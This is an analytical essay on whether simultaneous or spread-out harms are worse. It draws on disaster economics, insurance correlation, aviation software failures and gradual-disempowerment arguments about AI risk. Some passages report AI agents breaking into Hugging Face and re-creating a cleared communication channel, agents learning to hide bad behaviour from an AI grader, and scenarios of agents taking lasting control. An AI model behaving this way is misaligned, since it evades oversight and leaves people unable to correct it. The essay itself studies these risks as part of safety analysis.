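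Issa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A refined adaptive regional input-output model*, describe how a recent version works. At each step in time:

1. Each sector adds up its orders from other sectors, households, customers outside the region and owners who are rebuilding.
2. It produces as much as its working buildings and its supplies allow, using overtime or extra shifts if necessary.
3. If production and imports do not cover all the orders, every type of customer receives a reduced share. Rebuilding therefore slows down, and so does the return of lost capacity.

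Hallegatte estimated that Katrina caused $149 billion in losses, of which $107 billion were direct and $42 billion indirect. Hallegatte and Przyluski (2010) report in *The Economics of Natural Disasters* that, in the simulation of storms of other sizes, indirect losses were negligible or even negative when direct losses were below $50 billion. When direct losses were $200 billion, indirect losses were also $200 billion.

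A single disaster that did $200 billion of damage would therefore cost Louisiana about $400 billion in total, while ten disasters that each did $20 billion of damage would together cost about $200 billion if the state recovered from each before the next.

### How rebuilding time doubles the loss

*The Indirect Cost of Natural Disasters* (Hallegatte, 2015) offers a rule of thumb that gives similar results. The rule assumes that each dollar of destroyed capital reduces yearly production by about three times the interest rate, or 24 cents at a rate of 8%. The interest rate alone would understate the loss because it reflects the least productive capital in use. If a city loses one car, it can get by without the car that people drive least, but if it loses half its cars, people must give up much more valuable journeys.

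Production then recovers gradually, with 95% of the gap closed after N years. The total loss is the same as if the initial loss had continued for N/3 years, so

indirect loss = direct loss × 0.24 × N/3 = direct loss × 0.08 × N

Hallegatte assumes that Louisiana could repair damage of less than $50 billion in one year, $100 billion in five years and $200 billion in 12 years.

| How $200 billion of damage occurs | Years to rebuild each time | Indirect loss | Total loss |
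|---|---|---|---|
| Ten disasters of $20 billion | 1 | $16 billion | $216 billion |
| Two disasters of $100 billion | 5 | $80 billion | $280 billion |
| One disaster of $200 billion | 12 | $192 billion | $392 billion |

If rebuilding always took a year, all three totals would be $216 billion. They differ only because of the longer rebuilding times, which are assumptions, so the rule's agreement with the model is not independent evidence.

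However, rebuilding is often slow, even in rich countries. Repairs after Germany's 2002 floods cost €10 billion, as much as the country invested in ten days, but they took more than three years. Some owners have to wait for money and others for workers. After a chemical explosion in Toulouse in 2001, glaziers came from all over France, but there were still too few. In the Louisiana model, indirect losses fall rapidly if workers, equipment and money can come from elsewhere.

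### Bottlenecks between businesses

Small disasters cause so little indirect loss partly because undamaged factories have spare capacity. They can make up for a few closures but not for many at once, and the same is true of backup services.

Shortages can also stop businesses that suffered no damage. After the 1994 Northridge earthquake in Los Angeles, small businesses that had closed often cited power cuts and staff who couldn't get to work among their reasons. After Japan's earthquake and tsunami in 2011, Toyota planned to cut production in India by up to 70% because of supply shortages.

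Damage to a bottleneck can do less harm when it happens all at once. If a road has ten sections and each takes a month to repair, ten failures one after another close it for ten months. If all ten sections fail together and crews repair them at the same time, the road closes for one month. Simultaneous failures do more harm when they also block the alternative routes.

### When everyone needs a roofer

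Repairs cost more when many people need them at once, an effect called demand surge. *What We Know about Demand Surge* (Olsen and Porter, 2011) reports that it can add 20% or more to the cost of repairing the same damage. According to Lesani (2024), repair costs rose by 10% to 40% after Hurricane Katrina and by 50% after Cyclone Larry in Australia. *On the contribution of reconstruction labor wages and material prices*, another 2011 study by Olsen and Porter, modelled commercial repairs after storms and found increases of only 0.5% to 15%, with an uncertainty of eight percentage points.

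Wages seem to matter more than materials. *Demand surge following earthquakes* (Olsen, 2012) reports that labour costs drove the increases in that type of model. Shops can stockpile materials to prepare for shortages, which isn't possible with trained workers such as roofers. Houston retailers built up stocks of drywall around the time of Hurricane Harvey in 2017, according to Connect CRE's *A Look at Real Estate and Demand Surge Following Natural Disasters*.

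A 20% surge in repair costs would add $40 billion to the bill for $200 billion of damage. Much of that money is a transfer from owners and insurers to builders, so it isn't all a loss to society. Hallegatte and Przyluski point out that high wages attract workers from other regions, which speeds up rebuilding and may reduce the total loss even though victims pay more.

### Evidence from other disasters

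The exact shape of the Louisiana curve is uncertain. Hallegatte (2012), in *Modeling the roles of heterogeneity, substitution, and inventories*, found that results for Katrina were "extremely sensitive" to several uncertain assumptions. For example, bottlenecks became much worse when the model included limits on how well products from the same sector can replace one another. In *Modeling the Role of Inventories and Heterogeneity*, where businesses can draw on stocks, bottlenecks cause large losses in the first year and none after that. Issa and colleagues note that input-output models tend to overestimate losses, while models in which prices adjust freely tend to make recovery look too easy.

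The figures Issa and colleagues quote for three earthquakes fit the idea that indirect losses grow faster than damage. For each dollar of direct loss, Northridge (roughly $36 billion in direct losses) caused about 20 cents of indirect loss, the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake in China (roughly $230 billion) about 54 cents, and the 2011 earthquake in Japan (roughly $360 billion) about 59 cents. But three earthquakes in different countries are weak evidence, and the ratio barely rose between the two with the largest direct losses.

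Statistics on economic growth are mixed too. *When does a disaster become a systemic event?* (2018) says that average disasters typically have small effects on national output. But in a study that Hallegatte cites, the largest tenth of disasters reduced growth by 3% on average and the largest fifth by 0.8%, while smaller ones had no detectable effect.

Production can even rise during a recovery. When Hurricane Andrew hit Florida in 1992, only half of the construction workers there had jobs, so rebuilding employed people who would otherwise have been idle. Hallegatte argues that this is not a benefit of the disaster, since a government could have paid the same people to build houses without anyone losing a home. The effect also ends once everyone has work, which is another reason to expect larger disasters to cost disproportionately more.

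The evidence as a whole makes it likely that economic losses grow faster than the damage in very large disasters, but the doubling at $200 billion comes from one model of one state.

### Why insurers cannot pool correlated losses

Insurance can shorten a recovery by giving victims the money to rebuild. In Hallegatte's model of the 2005 floods in Mumbai, indirect losses were $455 million without insurance and $265 million if insurance paid for all repairs. But insurers find it much harder to cover losses that happen together.

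Suppose an insurer covers n companies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million loss. The average claim is $10,000 per company per year, and the standard deviation for one company, σ, is about $99,500. If the correlation between any two companies' losses is ρ, the variance of total claims is

nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²

The first part comes from the companies' separate risks and the second from all the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average claim per company, and its square root is the standard deviation:

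| Correlation | 1,000 companies | 1 million companies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3,100 | $100 |
| 0.1 | $31,600 | $31,500 |
| 1 | $99,500 | $99,500 |

Adding customers makes an insurer's average claim very predictable when claims are uncorrelated, but with a correlation of only 0.1, having a thousand times as many customers makes it barely more predictable.

How much capital the insurer needs depends on whether the losses happen together. To pay all claims from 1,000 companies in at least 99.5% of years, it needs $19 million if the losses are independent and $1 billion if they all happen at once. Premiums can provide the first $10 million, which leaves $9 million or $990 million to raise from investors. If investors want an extra 8% a year for putting their money at risk, each company must pay about $10,700 a year in the first case and $89,200 in the second, even though its expected loss is the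 same.

Insurers cover hurricanes, which damage many houses at once, because they can spread the risk over regions that the same storm will not hit. A flaw in an AI fleet, however, could cause claims in every region on the same day. Insurers could still cover a limited amount of AI risk by balancing it against unrelated risks such as house fires.

### What insurers have done about AI

In November 2025, TechRepublic's *Insurers Get Risk Averse With AI Coverage* reported that three large American insurers, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley, wanted regulators' permission to limit their exposure to claims about AI. One exclusion WR Berkley proposed would apply to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions immediately.

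Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's misfiring AI agent, but not a failure at an AI supplier that caused a thousand losses at once. If each loss were $400 million, the total would be $400 billion. The insurer Munich Re estimated that the whole cyber insurance market was worth nearly $15 billion in 2025 (quoted in Rooprai and Saini, 2026, *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*).

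In line with Kalinich's argument, the insurer Chubb agreed to cover some AI incidents but excluded events that could cause "widespread" incidents at the same time. Under such a policy, 1,000 companies whose AI agents failed separately might all receive compensation, but they might receive none if the agents failed together.

Other exclusions apply even to a single failure. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three standard clauses for American liability policies. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. By July 2026, more insurers were asking state regulators to let them use these clauses. Correlation is probably only part of the reason, since insurers also find individual claims hard to predict. One insurer, Mosaic, called the output of language models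 "a black box".

The law firm Jones Day (2026) found in April that many traditional policies still covered AI losses, and Munich Re, AXA XL and Armilla sell specialised AI insurance. Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* that the head of the insurance broker Marsh warned in October that broad exclusions would create confusion. He also said there had been very few claims so far and that the industry still needed to understand how the risks add up. Insurers are therefore acting on a fear of simultaneous claims, with little experience of them. In November, Lucas (2026) warned brokers in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that exclusions were spreading and that most of their clients had not checked their cover.

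### When the liable firm goes bankrupt

Without insurance, victims' compensation depends on how much the firm that harmed them can pay. Suppose an AI company has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million loss that the company must cover. If the losses are independent, about ten customers make a claim each year, and the company can pay the roughly $10 million out of its income.

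If one flaw would harm all 1,000 customers at once, the company has a 1% chance each year of owing $1 billion. If it has assets of $200 million, it goes bankrupt and victims receive at most 20 cents per dollar. They receive less if lenders have a prior claim on the assets. On average, at least $8 million of the $10 million in yearly losses goes unpaid.

Bankruptcy shifts the loss from the company to its victims and can also make harm more likely. Suppose the company could remove the shared flaw for $3 million a year, preventing an average of $10 million a year in losses. The company would save only $2 million a year in expected payments, because it can never lose more than its $200 million. Unless its owners care enough about future profits or reputation, they will leave the flaw in place. If the same losses were independent, preventing them would save the company the full $10 million.

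A very rich developer might be able to pay $1 billion, but a small firm that builds products on the developer's model might not. Governments sometimes help when nobody else will pay, as the US government did for some uninsured households after Katrina. Hallegatte warns that victims cannot know in advance how much this help will cover.

### When there is nothing to rebuild

A failure of AI agents may cause large losses without physical damage, as the CrowdStrike outage did when it cost Delta about $500 million. The problems with insurance and bankruptcy would still apply in full, because they depend on how much money is owed at once.

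Bottlenecks would also add to the losses when an AI service fails. Hallegatte and Przyluski cite a study of a hypothetical two-week blackout in Los Angeles. The lost production was worth about $250 million, but the total cost was about $13 billion, or $2.8 billion if businesses could easily reschedule their work. An AI service is like electricity in that a company cannot stock up on the answers it will need next week. Competitors could replace some of the lost production, but not if they relied on the same model.

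Demand surge might raise the wages of people who can restore data or investigate failures, although nobody seems to have measured this for AI. Limits on reconstruction spending would matter much less, because software can often be running again within days, while Louisiana might need 12 years to rebuild. The $50 billion threshold in Hallegatte's model reflects how quickly one state can repair its buildings, so it can't be used to estimate how large an AI failure would have to be before its indirect costs rose steeply.

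## Learning between one failure and the next

Time between harms can prevent some of them, because engineers who have seen one failure may fix its cause before the next. The same defect can therefore do much more damage when the failures come close together.

### Ten harms or a thousand

Suppose a defect will cause each of 1,000 copies of a model to fail once, and engineers can fix every copy ten days after the first failure. If one copy fails each day, the fix arrives after ten or eleven failures and prevents the rest. If all the copies fail on the first day, the fix arrives too late to prevent any of the failures.

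More generally, if r copies fail each day and the response takes T days, then

number of harms = 1 + r × T

up to a maximum of one per copy. The 1 is the first failure. The response time T includes noticing that something is wrong, finding the cause, writing a fix and delivering it.

| Failures per day | Fix after 10 days | Fix after 5 days | Fix after 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 6 | 2 |
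| 10 | 101 | 51 | 11 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 501 | 101 |
| All at once | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A quicker response is very useful when failures are spread out, but it can't help if they have all happened already. People can also reduce r by halting the fleet while engineers work on the fix.

If there is a 1% chance each year that such a defect exists and strikes, the expected number of harms is about 0.11 a year if the failures come one a day and 10 a year if they all come at once. Someone who gives every harm the same weight should consider the simultaneous hazard about 90 times worse. The two fleets of 1,000 agents had equal expected deaths only because the comparison left out anything people might do after the first death.

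### The value of finding out first

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher used the development of wild land to explain why it can be better to wait for information before doing something irreversible. A landowner can put off building until next year, but can't get the wilderness back after building. Keeping the choice open therefore has a value, which economists call option value, even for someone who doesn't mind risk.

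Suppose a company can switch 1,000 agents to a new model now, or switch ten and wait a month before switching the rest. The new model is worth an extra $500 per agent per month, but has a 10% chance of a flaw that would cost $50,000 per agent in the first month. Waiting costs the company about $450,000 on average in lost benefits from the other 990 agents, but avoids an average loss of $4.95 million because the company will not switch those agents if the first ten go wrong.

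The trial is worthwhile only if it can reveal the flaw. If the flaw appears only on a particular date next year, as in the airliners' clock software example, the company loses a month's benefits without finding the flaw.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea. A faulty sensor had indicated that the nose was too high, and software called MCAS kept pushing it down. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after its software also received faulty sensor data. The first crash killed 189 people and the second killed 157, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

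The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes what happened in the 132 days between the crashes. Eight days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA reminded pilots how to handle this kind of failure. By then it had decided that MCAS needed a design change. In December, its engineers estimated that without one, the fleet could have more than 15 further fatal crashes over its 30-year life, killing over 2,900 people. They expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019. Meanwhile, the FAA let the aircraft keep flying, and Boeing delivered nearly 150 more, bringing the fleet to 387.

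The estimate implied little danger in the short term. Fifteen crashes in 30 years among an expected fleet of 4,800 aircraft is one every two years. With about 350 aircraft, the same rate per aircraft would mean one crash in about 27 years, or roughly a 2% chance of a crash between December and July.

However, the FAA had assumed that only one pilot in 100 would react wrongly. If one in ten did, the chance would have been nearly 20%. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the fault in a simulator, long enough to lose a real aircraft. In its guidance, the FAA expects pilots to react within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing shared this result with the FAA or its customers.

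The Lion Air crash was a reason to doubt the FAA's estimate. It happened after 17 months of service, as the fleet grew from zero to about 240 aircraft. At the estimated rate, the chance of a crash in that period would have been about 2%. The true rate was probably higher, unless the reminder to pilots had made flying the MAX much safer.

In February 2019, FAA officials told two members of Congress that the first crash was a "one-off". A review of MCAS was still with the agency's managers when the Ethiopian aircraft crashed, according to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform*. The FAA grounded the fleet three days later, after several foreign regulators had done so.

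The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's steps after the crashes were in line with its usual process for assessing risk, HSToday reports. The inspector general made seven recommendations for improving that process, and the FAA accepted them all, according to AVweb.

### The Airbus A320

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark began to descend without a command from its pilots. The autopilot corrected the descent after several seconds, according to Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family*. The law firm Clyde & Co's *Airbus safety issues demonstrate airlines resilience to minimise disruption* (2025) mentions 15 reported injuries and a diversion to Tampa.

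Airbus (2025) announced on 28 November that intense solar radiation might corrupt data essential to the flight controls, and asked airlines to act immediately. The problem affected about 6,000 aircraft, more than half of the A320 fleet. ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* reports that EASA ordered airlines to ground affected aircraft from 30 November until they had installed a safe version of the control computer.

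Airbus and the regulators issued a fleet-wide order 29 days after one non-fatal event, and gave airlines about two more days to carry it out. Nobody knows how many accidents this prevented. But the aircraft flew with the flaw for those 29 days, and a severe solar storm could have exposed many of them to the same trigger at once.

The comparison is a little unfair to Boeing and the FAA, because the A320 was much easier to fix. Airlines could go back to earlier software, as the FAA required according to Dataconomy's *Solar radiation bug forces grounding of 6000 Airbus A320 jets* (2025). *Airbus Warns A320 Fleet Needs Software Fix After Incident* (Kammel and Philip, 2025) reports that most of the aircraft needed only a simple update in the cockpit. The 737 MAX had no earlier version of MCAS to return to, so grounding it meant keeping it out of service for months. That made grounding more expensive,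 but it also meant that passengers would face the risk for longer if the FAA did nothing.

### When failures teach the wrong lesson

Early failures can make people more confident instead of more careful. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had damaged seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights. Each time the shuttle returned safely, engineers and managers at NASA found it easier to treat the damage as acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

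The Hugging Face break-in might be read the same way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that a more capable group of agents with similar motives could have been catastrophic, though the incident is easy to dismiss because it hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months such a group might be able to take over computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought every leading AI company should act as if the incident had happened to it.

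Even when people take a failure seriously, the fix may be wrong. The 737 MAX had an alert to warn pilots when its two angle sensors disagreed. In 2015, a supplier corrected a different fault in the display, and the correction made the alert work only on aircraft with an optional indicator, which fewer than 20% had. Boeing tested the correction, found that the original fault was gone and accepted it. Two years later the company discovered the problem with the alert but decided not to fix it until 2020. The House Transportation Committee estimates that Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with the disabled alert by the time of the Lion Air crash.

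Failures may also be too few to reveal a pattern. Suppose a fleet has five incidents a day from unrelated causes, and a new flaw adds r more per day. Over t days, the number of unrelated incidents typically varies by about √(5t). If the extra incidents stand out only once they exceed twice that variation, engineers need about 20/r² days to notice them.

| Extra incidents per day | Days to notice | Harms from the flaw by then |
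|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 2,000 | 200 |

In this example, the slower flaw does more harm before anyone notices it, so harms can be too spread out for people to learn from them by counting. People can avoid this problem by investigating a single case thoroughly, as Airbus did when it acted after one flight. This requires good records of what the system did and someone with the time to study them.

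### How fast copies act

A developer can withdraw a model from its own servers far more quickly than airlines can update 6,000 aircraft, but the model's copies also act far more quickly. If a flaw makes one action in a million harmful, a fleet of copies that takes a billion actions a day causes about 42 harms an hour. The fleet would cause about 54 harms if the developer withdrew the model after 78 minutes, as CrowdStrike did with its faulty update, and 29,000 if the withdrawal took 29 days.

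Even a quick response can be too slow if the failures arrive faster. CrowdStrike's update crashed an average of more than 100,000 computers a minute in the 78 minutes before the company withdrew it.

With AI agents, noticing the problem may take longest. Anderson notes that OpenAI had deliberately disabled monitoring during the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI cleared the agents' original message board without detecting what it was, so it learned nothing from interrupting their communication, and the agents eventually set the board up again.

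Anderson recommends that the model monitoring a fleet differ from the one running it, and ideally come from a different model family. Otherwise the flaw that causes the failures may also stop the monitor from noticing them. Similarly, if training still rewards bad behaviour, adding an AI grader to catch it may teach the agents to hide it better. Reported incidents would then fall whether or not the agents had improved, and engineers would take longer to notice the next failure.

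Learning also depends on who hears about a failure. Suppose ten companies run copies of the same model, and each company's engineers need to see five similar failures before they recognise a shared flaw. Five failures in total are enough for all ten companies to recognise it if they report failures to one another, but it may take 50 if each company keeps its failures to itself.

Boeing's silence about its test pilot shows what can happen without such reports. In November 2026, Amodei proposed a law that would make AI companies publicly disclose serious incidents. He also wants them to give access to independent evaluators, who would report incidents as part of their work, and Anthropic has already begun working with some. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) welcomes American steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China, which could matter if a flaw crossed borders. But a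 duty to disclose "serious" incidents could miss the harmless early ones, which companies can learn from before anyone is hurt.

### A waiting period for new models

In the same November essay, Amodei proposes a delay before a much more capable model may help improve future models. He suggests 60 to 90 days at first and would let a government agency extend the period substantially (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). He presents the delay as a way to stop AI from improving itself faster than people can follow. It would also give people time to find a model's flaws before the model passes them on to its successors.

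How much they could find depends on how often a flaw appears. If it appears at random times, the chance of seeing it at least once during the wait is as follows.

| How often the flaw appears, on average | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a week | 86% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Once a month | 37% | 86% | 95% |
| Once a year | 4% | 15% | 22% |

Anthropic has adopted the shortest of these periods, 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) suggests that it chose this over the recommended 60 to 90 days because of competition and pressure from investors. Amodei says the company may lengthen its wait. Airbus took 29 days after one incident to produce a fix that mostly involved restoring old software, so 14 days would probably be enough to notice a frequent problem but not to understand and correct a difficult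 one.

The 14-day wait can also miss some flaws. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic's staff may use a new model for safety and security work during that time, but not for research meant to make later models more capable. If a flaw appears only when the model does that research, nobody will see it until the wait is over, unless testers imitate the research closely enough to trigger it.

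Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, supports the idea but wants a longer period. The group's model predicts that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks. Both are middle estimates from very wide ranges. Lifland also doubts that a year or two is enough time to learn how to make AI safe when it is far more capable than people, and thinks this requires many years of slower development.

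Extra time is useful only if there is something to study. Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of capable agents. He now thinks researchers could learn a great deal from current models. Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, which it says helped it find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. This is evidence that a company can put a delay to use, though it's unclear from the number alone how serious the issues were or whether any concerned the behaviour of its models.

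### When nobody can correct the mistake

Some failures could leave nobody able to respond, for example if agents took lasting control of the systems people would need to stop them. The response time T would then be infinite, so spacing out the later harms would save nobody. People would have to learn from warnings that came before the failure.

Suppose minor incidents are ten times as frequent as an uncorrectable failure with the same cause. If people fix the cause immediately after the first minor incident, the chance that the failure comes first is 1 in 11, or about 9%. If they explain away nine incidents out of ten, useful warnings are as frequent as the failure, and the chance that the failure comes first rises to 50%.

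## When spread-out harms are worse

Time between harms helps only if people respond to the early ones. A disaster can force a government to act, while a hazard that kills people one at a time may continue for decades. Some researchers also fear that small harms from AI, none of which seems serious enough to stop, could gradually weaken a society until it collapses.

### Disasters attract attention

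The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984 for a crisis that makes people in government notice a problem. Thomas Birkland later narrowed the term to events that are sudden and fairly rare, harm a particular place or group, and become known to officials and the public at almost the same time (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, *During Disaster*, 2021). The wreck of the oil tanker Exxon Valdez off Alaska in 1989 was such an event. It ended a long deadlock in Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. In *After Disaster*, Birkland also examines earthquakes, hurricanes and nuclear accidents, and asks why only some of them changed policy.

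Officials usually learn of scattered deaths through statistics, and Kingdon thought statistics often need a push from an event before anyone acts on them. This can make a spread-out hazard deadlier in the long run. Suppose one hazard kills ten people a year, one at a time, and nobody responds. Another has a 1% chance each year of killing 1,000 people at once, and a new law removes it after that happens. Both begin with ten expected deaths a year. Over a century, the first kills 1,000 people and the second kills 634 on average, because the disaster can happen only once. But if engineers removed the first hazard after five deaths, it would be far less deadly than the second.

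Gun deaths in the United States show how uneven attention can be. Poliquin, Luca and Malhotra, in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, count 856,897 firearm deaths between 1989 and 2014. Public mass shootings caused 940 of them, about 0.1%, while suicides made up more than half. Yet a single mass shooting increased the number of gun bills introduced in the state where it happened by about 15% over the following year.

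More bills did not lead to stricter laws. A mass shooting led to a 75% increase in new laws that loosened gun restrictions in Republican-controlled legislatures, and had no significant effect on the laws passed in Democratic-controlled ones. After a gunman killed 21 people at a Texas school in 2022, two Republican state representatives helped advance a bill to raise the minimum age for buying semi-automatic rifles, but the bill died. A more recent study of votes on more than 15,000 gun bills, described in ProMarket, suggests that such defections are still rare.

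DeLeo and colleagues note that governments tend to act after experience has accumulated, and that a single event is often not enough to prompt them. They add that rapidly worsening statistics can have the same effect as a disaster, as in the Ebola epidemic of 2014.

Slow reform is possible too. The US Congress passed its first major vehicle safety law in 1966, when about 5.5 people died for every 100 million miles driven. By 2014 the rate was about 1.1. This improvement came from decades of changes to cars, roads and drivers' habits, and no single crash caused it. Scattered deaths can therefore lead to a large response if somebody keeps counting them, though many people may die in the meantime.

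### Harms that are hard to trace

When a dam collapses, the cause of the deaths below it is usually clear. But when a factory's pollution causes a few more cases of a common disease, nobody can tell which patients would have been healthy without the factory. This matters in court, where a victim usually has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose 100 people in a town would get the disease anyway, and no other evidence separates them from the factory's victims. If the factory causes 100 or fewer extra cases, none of the patients can meet that standard.

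| Extra cases from the factory | Chance that it caused any one case | Cases it must pay for |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 0 |
| 90 | 47% | 0 |
| 150 | 60% | 250 |

The factory pays nothing for the first 90 cases it causes, so the threat of lawsuits gives it no reason to prevent them. Even victims who could prove their case may not sue if each has lost $5,000 and a lawsuit costs $20,000.

Insurance can also leave spread-out harms uncovered. Pooling works better for independent losses than for simultaneous ones, but an insurer pays only for a loss that someone can connect to the policy. From the early 1970s, standard American liability policies covered pollution only if it was "sudden and accidental", which left gradual leaks uninsured.

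Lawyers and legislators have partial remedies. Victims can share the cost of a class action, and a government can tax pollution without identifying anyone it harmed. In 1998, 46 US states settled claims against tobacco companies for about $206 billion over 25 years. The states had sued over the cost of treating smokers, so they could rely on statistics about whole populations. But in 1950, almost half a century earlier, researchers had published strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer.

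When harms happen at once, victims can easily identify the responsible firm, but it may go bankrupt before it has paid them all.

### Getting used to a worsening problem

People often judge a year by comparing it with recent ones. Suppose a hazard kills 100 people in its first year and deaths then rise by 5% a year. If officials investigate only when deaths are at least 20% above the average of the previous five years, they will never investigate, because each year is only about 15% above that average. After 50 years, the hazard will be killing about 1,150 people a year.

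The remedy is easy in this case, because an official who compared each year with the first would notice the problem within four years. The comparison works only if someone kept records at the beginning and everyone still counts deaths the same way. It is harder to make for a loss such as declining trust in news, which has no agreed measure.

People can also get used to disasters if they happen often. Habituation is therefore an argument against gradual or repeated harm, but it doesn't help much in comparing one disaster with a steady number of deaths that people have always thought too high.

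### Small losses that add up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI might destroy humanity or permanently cripple it. In a decisive catastrophe, an extremely powerful system does this suddenly. In an accumulative one, smaller disruptions weaken society over many years, until it collapses from a shock it could once have survived.

Kasirzadeh imagines this happening in 2040. By then, propaganda and surveillance have destroyed much of people's trust in institutions, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and countries are too busy with their own crises to help one another. The harms from the attack happen all at once, but society might have recovered from them without the earlier damage.

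*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) similarly argues that several kinds of harm from AI could do much more damage together than the sum of what each would do alone. Bales claims only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to investigate, and deliberately focuses on what might go wrong.

A simple model shows when slow damage is worse. Suppose a society collapses once it has 100 units of unrepaired damage, and makes repairs only after a year with at least 50 units of new damage. Total damage is 120 units in each case.

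| How the damage arrives | Repairs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All in one day | None in time | Collapse at once |
| Two shocks of 60, ten years apart | Complete after each shock | Survival |
| 6 units a year for 20 years | None | Collapse in the 17th year |

The slow damage is worse than two large shocks, because people never notice enough of it in one year to start repairs. A single blow is at least as bad as the slow damage, because it leads to the same collapse 17 years sooner. If people routinely repaired 5 units a year, only 20 units of the slow damage would remain after 20 years.

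In the model's third case, the harms are a year apart, but each arrives before anyone has repaired the last, so they count as simultaneous. Kasirzadeh's account therefore implies that spacing harms out achieves little without repair, but it gives no reason to prefer harms that arrive together.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms, and proposes in response a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their data, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system.

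### Losing control gradually

*What failure looks like*, an influential 2019 essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, describes a slow loss of control. AI makes it easier to achieve goals that people can measure, but those goals may differ from what people want. Police forces, for example, might use AI to reduce complaints by hiding their failures, without reducing crime. For a while people correct such problems with better measures, but eventually the system becomes too complex for them to understand. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

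Christiano also describes a sudden ending, in which a war or a cyberattack sets off failures in many automated systems at once. Preventing small failures could leave people less prepared for this. Christiano suggests that if people are good at preventing small failures, they may never have a medium-sized one that serves as a warning.

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) give a more economic explanation in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people's interests only because they needed people to take part. That need disappears as AI replaces people, and anyone who refuses to use AI loses out to competitors who use it. Trouble in one area also spreads to others. For instance, a government that raised most of its revenue from automated companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

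*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is sceptical, arguing that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond, with AI's help, whereas an AI takeover may be too late to stop by the time it is obvious. It adds that people would still own companies and could tax whatever AI systems earned. The loss of wages might then leave a few people with most of the wealth, but it would still belong to humans. The essay guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI (AI that reliably does what people intend) is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

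However, the same essay also gives a stronger version of the danger. People might come to prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down the risks, and might treat anyone who warned them as an enemy, in which case extra time would do little good. Defenders of Kulveit and colleagues can also reply that companies and governments deploy most AI, and may serve people's interests less well than they appear to.

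In the comments on Christiano's essay, Carl Shulman doubted that a slow decline could last. He argued that if AI is fairly well aligned, people will quickly use it to improve alignment further and undo earlier damage, and that if they can no longer do that, they will soon lose almost all control. Christiano agreed that the slow phase could look quite brief to an observer. People would then have little time to respond between harms, which makes the scenario more like a simultaneous disaster.

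Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues, for including only feedback that increases the danger. Jedlička argues that people would also protest, organise and change the law, but isn't entirely reassured, because the expectation of very powerful AI might itself cause serious social conflict.

None of these scenarios has a measured probability. They are most convincing where the losses are hard to reverse and people have no agreed way to measure them. The critics' case is stronger where people can measure and repair the losses.

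### Deaths caused by avoiding disasters

Giving too much weight to disasters can make scattered deaths more common. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Germany decided to close its nuclear plants early. The economists Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha estimated that the policy could have led to 1,100 more deaths a year from air pollution (World Nuclear News, *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out*, 2020). They used hourly records and a machine-learning model to predict how much electricity each plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open.

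Coal plants replaced much of the lost electricity, and local air pollution rose by around 12%. The Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* puts the total cost at $12.2 billion a year, including $8.7 billion from pollution. The figure of 1,100 deaths a year is a statistical estimate, since nobody can identify the victims, and it depends on assumptions about how deadly the extra pollution was. The version of the study published in 2022 put the total cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths.

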